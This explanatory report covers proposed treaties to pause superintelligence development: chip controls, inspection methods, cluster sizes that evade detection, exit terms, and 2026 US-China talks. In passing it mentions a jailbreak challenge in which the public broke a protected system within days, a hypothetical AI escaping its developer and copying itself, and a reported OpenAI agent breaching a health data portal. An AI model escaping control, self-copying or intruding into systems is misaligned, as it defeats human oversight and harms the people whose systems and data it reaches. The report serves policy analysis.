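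Members would normally refuse to sell AI chips or the equipment for making them to any country outside the treaty. Countries that joined could buy chips and use them under inspection. The Montreal Protocol's trade limits worked in a similar way, but did not persuade countries that could make their own CFCs to join. This problem would be smaller for AI if China joined, because the main rival to the American and allied chip supply chain would then be inside the treaty.

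If a country tried to build superintelligence anyway, members could respond with sanctions and visa bans. As a last resort, they could sabotage its computers, seize its chips or bomb its data centres. Other members would promise not to retaliate against an attack that met the treaty's conditions. The attacker would have to state publicly what it was targeting and stop once the threat had ended.

A country could withdraw after twelve months' notice, but in that time it would have to hand over or disable its large chip clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment. Members could still attack it later if it resumed dangerous work. These terms close the gap that North Korea used when it left the Non-Proliferation Treaty with its nuclear plants intact. They also make joining a much bigger commitment, because a government would give up any realistic chance of returning to AI development alone.

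### What inspectors could check now

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) concludes that countries could probably verify many kinds of AI agreement even if they needed to do so very soon. Most of the technical methods it examines still need years of research, but inspectors with enough physical access could often do without them.

| What inspectors want to know | What they could do now or soon | What needs more research |
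|---|---|---|
| Where the chips are | Visit data centres, count chips and install cameras | Chips that report their own location and resist tampering |
| Whether a data centre is training a large model | Slow the connections between groups of chips | Secure devices that check what each chip is doing |
| Whether a developer has shown them its real model | Run basic checks with security features in existing chips | Chips that a government cannot tamper with, and better tests of what a model can do |

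Slowing the connections between chips is one of the more promising methods. Training requires large numbers of chips to exchange data constantly, while answering a user's question requires far less traffic. Inspectors could let a group of 128 chips communicate quickly with each other but only slowly with the rest of the building. The group could then answer questions but could not efficiently join a large training run.

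Inspectors could also ask a data centre to account for how its chips were used. At the speeds assumed in the draft treaty, 10,000 H100s can do about 2.6 × 10²⁵ calculations in 30 days. A banned run could use less than 4% of that, so the operator would have to account for more than 96% of its computing to rule one out. With 100,000 chips, it would have to account for more than 99.6%. Larger data centres are therefore harder to clear by this method alone, although they are easier to find.

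Small clusters have the opposite problem. The table shows how hard clusters are to find, as estimated by Scher and colleagues, and how long each would take to reach the threshold at which training is banned.

| Number of H100s | Time to do 10²⁴ calculations | How hard they are to find |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 hours | Easy, because satellites can see the building and its power supply |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | Probably easy |
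| 1,000 | 12 days | Unclear |
| 100 | 4 months | Probably difficult |
| 16 | 2 years | Difficult |

A government could therefore break the limit with a cluster small enough to hide. But companies have already trained dozens of models above the limit without building superintelligence. A training run a thousand times larger than the limit would take about 32 years on 1,000 chips and about four months on 100,000. Small hidden clusters become a serious danger mainly if training methods improve or someone links many clusters together.

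Scher and Thiergart would track chips from the factory instead of relying on satellites to find secret data centres, because they expect cheats to spread one training run across many sites. Tracking new chips is practical because very few companies can make advanced AI chips. Tracking chips already sold is harder, and Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably taken between 100,000 and a million H100s into China.

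Algorithmic research is the hardest activity to monitor, because a few people with ordinary computers may be able to do it. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps hundreds are critical to frontier work. Inspectors could interview these people, track where they work and place auditors in high-risk organisations. But tens of millions of people may have some technical knowledge of AI, and someone the inspectors weren't watching could develop a new approach.

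The draft would also protect informants and offer them asylum. This would help, but even a project with a huge staff can stay hidden for years, as the Soviet biological weapons programme did.

In the earlier nuclear example, a clean report from inspections that caught cheats 80% of the time raised a government's confidence in its neighbour from 40% to 77%. If inspections caught secret AI research only 20% of the time, a clean report would raise it to just 45%, still below the 50% the government needed before it would abstain. A treaty could therefore be fragile even with good inspections of data centres, if research alone were enough to win the race.

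Checking what existing models are used for is also difficult. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues thought it was not obvious that existing models could do much to advance AI research. Rendall and colleagues suggest that AI may already be starting to speed up its own development, because coding agents now do much of the engineering. If they are right, inspectors would have to monitor what models are used for as well as how new ones are trained.

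Under the draft, a member could request a *challenge inspection* of a suspicious site, and the host would have to open it within 24 hours, but only if the executive council agreed unanimously. This is a weakness because the United States or China could block an inspection of its own territory, though a refusal would look suspicious. Inspectors would still be present at declared sites, and each country could use its spies and satellites, but the veto applies to suspicious sites, where an inspection would matter most.

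### How would the pause end?

Scher and colleagues suggest lifting the limits only when researchers have had years of success in solving alignment problems, experts agree that the methods would work on superintelligence, and governments can prevent misuse. They leave the exact conditions open. They also want a single, internationally monitored project to carry out any further development.

In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) surveyed earlier arms and environmental treaties and found none that specified when it would have achieved its purpose and could end. Most dealt instead with members that wanted to leave early. Finke then compared conditions for relaxing a limit on training by how accurately each would track the danger, how easily states could tell that it had been met, and how much freedom it would leave them.

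| When the limit is relaxed | Tracks the danger | Easy to verify | Leaves states free | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No condition set | Medium | High | Low | The limit may outlast the danger |
| After a fixed time | Low | High | Medium | Developers can prepare to race when it ends |
| When extraordinary events let a member withdraw | Low | Low | High | Others may dispute the reason |
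| After a period without AI incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Someone could stage an incident |
| When a joint global project exists | Medium | High | Low | It needs unprecedented cooperation |
| When safety research and society are ready | High | Medium | Medium | Nobody agrees on what "ready" means |

Readiness is hard to define. Finke describes an experiment in which testers spent 3,000 hours trying to make a protected AI system produce harmful answers. None succeeded on all ten test cases. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded on all ten within five days. A treaty that accepted the first result as proof of safety would have lifted its limits too soon.

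Finke recommends a five-year agreement that creates an organisation to propose the conditions for relaxing the limits. If the members could not agree on those conditions by the end, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it lapse. A member could also leave with four months' notice, a period based on the shortest time anyone has taken to build a frontier data centre. Finke includes this exit only because a country outside the treaty might be able to catch up.

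An end date makes it easier for a government to join a pause. Suppose a government values the added safety from a pause at 8, gained mostly in the first few years, and expects to lose 1 a year in benefits from AI. A five-year pause is worth 8 − 5 = 3, so the government joins. If the pause has no end date and the government sees only a 10% chance each year that the others will agree to lift it, it should expect to wait ten years. The pause is then worth 8 − 10 = −2, so the government stays out.

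A pause without an agreed end is also harder to keep. Members will probably disagree about when the danger has passed, and a member that thinks it has may see no lawful way to resume except by quitting the treaty. The others may expect this and prepare to resume as well.

But an end date also gives more power to the member keenest to restart. If the agreement lapses unless everyone renews it, one government can end the pause by refusing. If it continues unless everyone agrees to stop, one government can keep it going. Finke's plan mostly has the first problem, and the institute's draft the second. Scher and colleagues accept that a five-year pause might greatly reduce the risk, but worry that it would be too short. The five-year agreement seems more realistic for a government that is unsure how dangerous AI is.

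### Would it be too late, too weak or too dangerous?

A treaty could easily take longer to negotiate than AI takes to become dangerous. Scher and colleagues propose starting with smaller steps that do not require a full treaty. The United States and China could first issue a joint declaration and set up secure communications, then tell each other about their most powerful systems and give notice of large training runs. Binding limits would come later. Either country could also halt AI development at home while it negotiated.

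The 1963 test ban showed that a treaty can be drafted quickly once governments agree on the main terms. The delay comes from governments that do not yet want an agreement. Scher and colleagues concede that neither Washington nor Beijing was worried enough in mid-2025 to stop. A draft prepared in advance would save time after a serious scare, but only if there were still time to use it.

Another objection is that a member could cheat, or openly abandon the treaty while its chips were still in place. With 100,000 chips, it would exceed the training limit within three hours. Members could reduce this risk by destroying existing chips and factories in advance, since a member that broke the treaty might then need a decade to rebuild. Scher and colleagues reject this because it would also end the useful work that chips do. They mention less drastic options, such as switches that would let the United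 States and China permanently shut off each other's chips. Few armed forces would accept such a switch in a computer they relied on, so the switches would probably have to be limited to civilian data centres.

Enforcement could also start a war. Scher and colleagues' precedents for using force include the sabotage of Iranian centrifuges, the bombing of Iraq in 1998 and the attacks on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. Neither country had nuclear weapons. Russia does, so bombing a data centre there would be far more dangerous, and neither the United States nor China could safely enforce the treaty against the other by force. The council might not restrain a reckless attack, because the United States or China could veto a ruling against itself.

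A race without a treaty also risks war. Rendall and colleagues warn that a country might fear that a rival's AI would find its submarines or stop its missiles, which could make it quicker to attack in a crisis. Such fears could be dangerous even if false. A treaty that relied mainly on denying chips to outsiders, and left military action to each country's existing right of self-defence, would keep most of the benefit with less danger, but it would be weaker against a country that already had enough chips.

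Shlomit Wagman, a former head of Israel's anti-money-laundering authority, has proposed shared warning signs and enforceable brakes that would not depend on trust between governments. Some people think any agreement is hopeless because the United States and China lack that trust. Under her approach, governments could, for instance, all agree in advance to halt a certain kind of training if an AI system escaped its developer's control and copied itself elsewhere. A government that thinks this will never happen gives up little by agreeing, and one that fears it gains a promise that the others would halt too.

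Such a plan needs less trust than an immediate halt, but other countries must still be able to find out about the warning sign. The country where it appears may be the only one that knows about it, and would have a strong reason to stay quiet if reporting it meant stopping its own companies. Wagman's approach would therefore work best if outsiders could detect the sign, as with an attack on foreign computers, or if inspectors were already inside the laboratories. It would also fail if the first warning sign came too late for anyone to stop the system.

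### Where diplomacy stands

President Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed in Washington in September 2026 to hold talks on the risks and benefits of AI and to create a channel for reporting incidents. The two governments issued nearly identical statements, quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The White House called the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using Trump's preferred name for AI, and China called them the "AI Dialogue". Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reports that China's foreign ministry said it respected the American wording without adopting it.

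The announcement of a US-China communication channel for AI incidents left out most of what would make the channel useful. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) notes that the announcement gave no starting date and did not specify which incidents would count or what information the two sides would share.

The next round of talks was due in November. On 11 November the Russian state agency Sputnik reported that the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, had described the dialogue as established and the warning channel as still being set up. Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) adds that he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. These measures do not limit what either country may build. They correspond to the early steps in Scher and colleagues' plan, which come well before any ban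 on training.

Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, thinks the September results may be close to the most the current relationship allows. He says the United States leads in AI, but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. In the assurance game, a government in China's position would accept limits only if it feared a race more than it hoped to win one. McGuire still thinks the talks could help both governments understand the risks.

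The White House also signed an accord with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI on 29 September. The Associated Press reports that the companies agreed to internal safety controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee them. The accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court. No foreign government is a party, so it is not a treaty, and it gives China no right to see what the auditor finds.

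The incident channel will also depend on what each government knows about its own companies. VOA reports that, after the attack on Hugging Face, Australia said an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. Paul Triolo, a technology policy analyst, told VOA that the two governments would probably use the channel if an AI agent from one country gained unauthorised access to computers in the other. He said both governments would first need rules requiring their main AI companies to report serious incidents, and then to agree on which ones to pass on.
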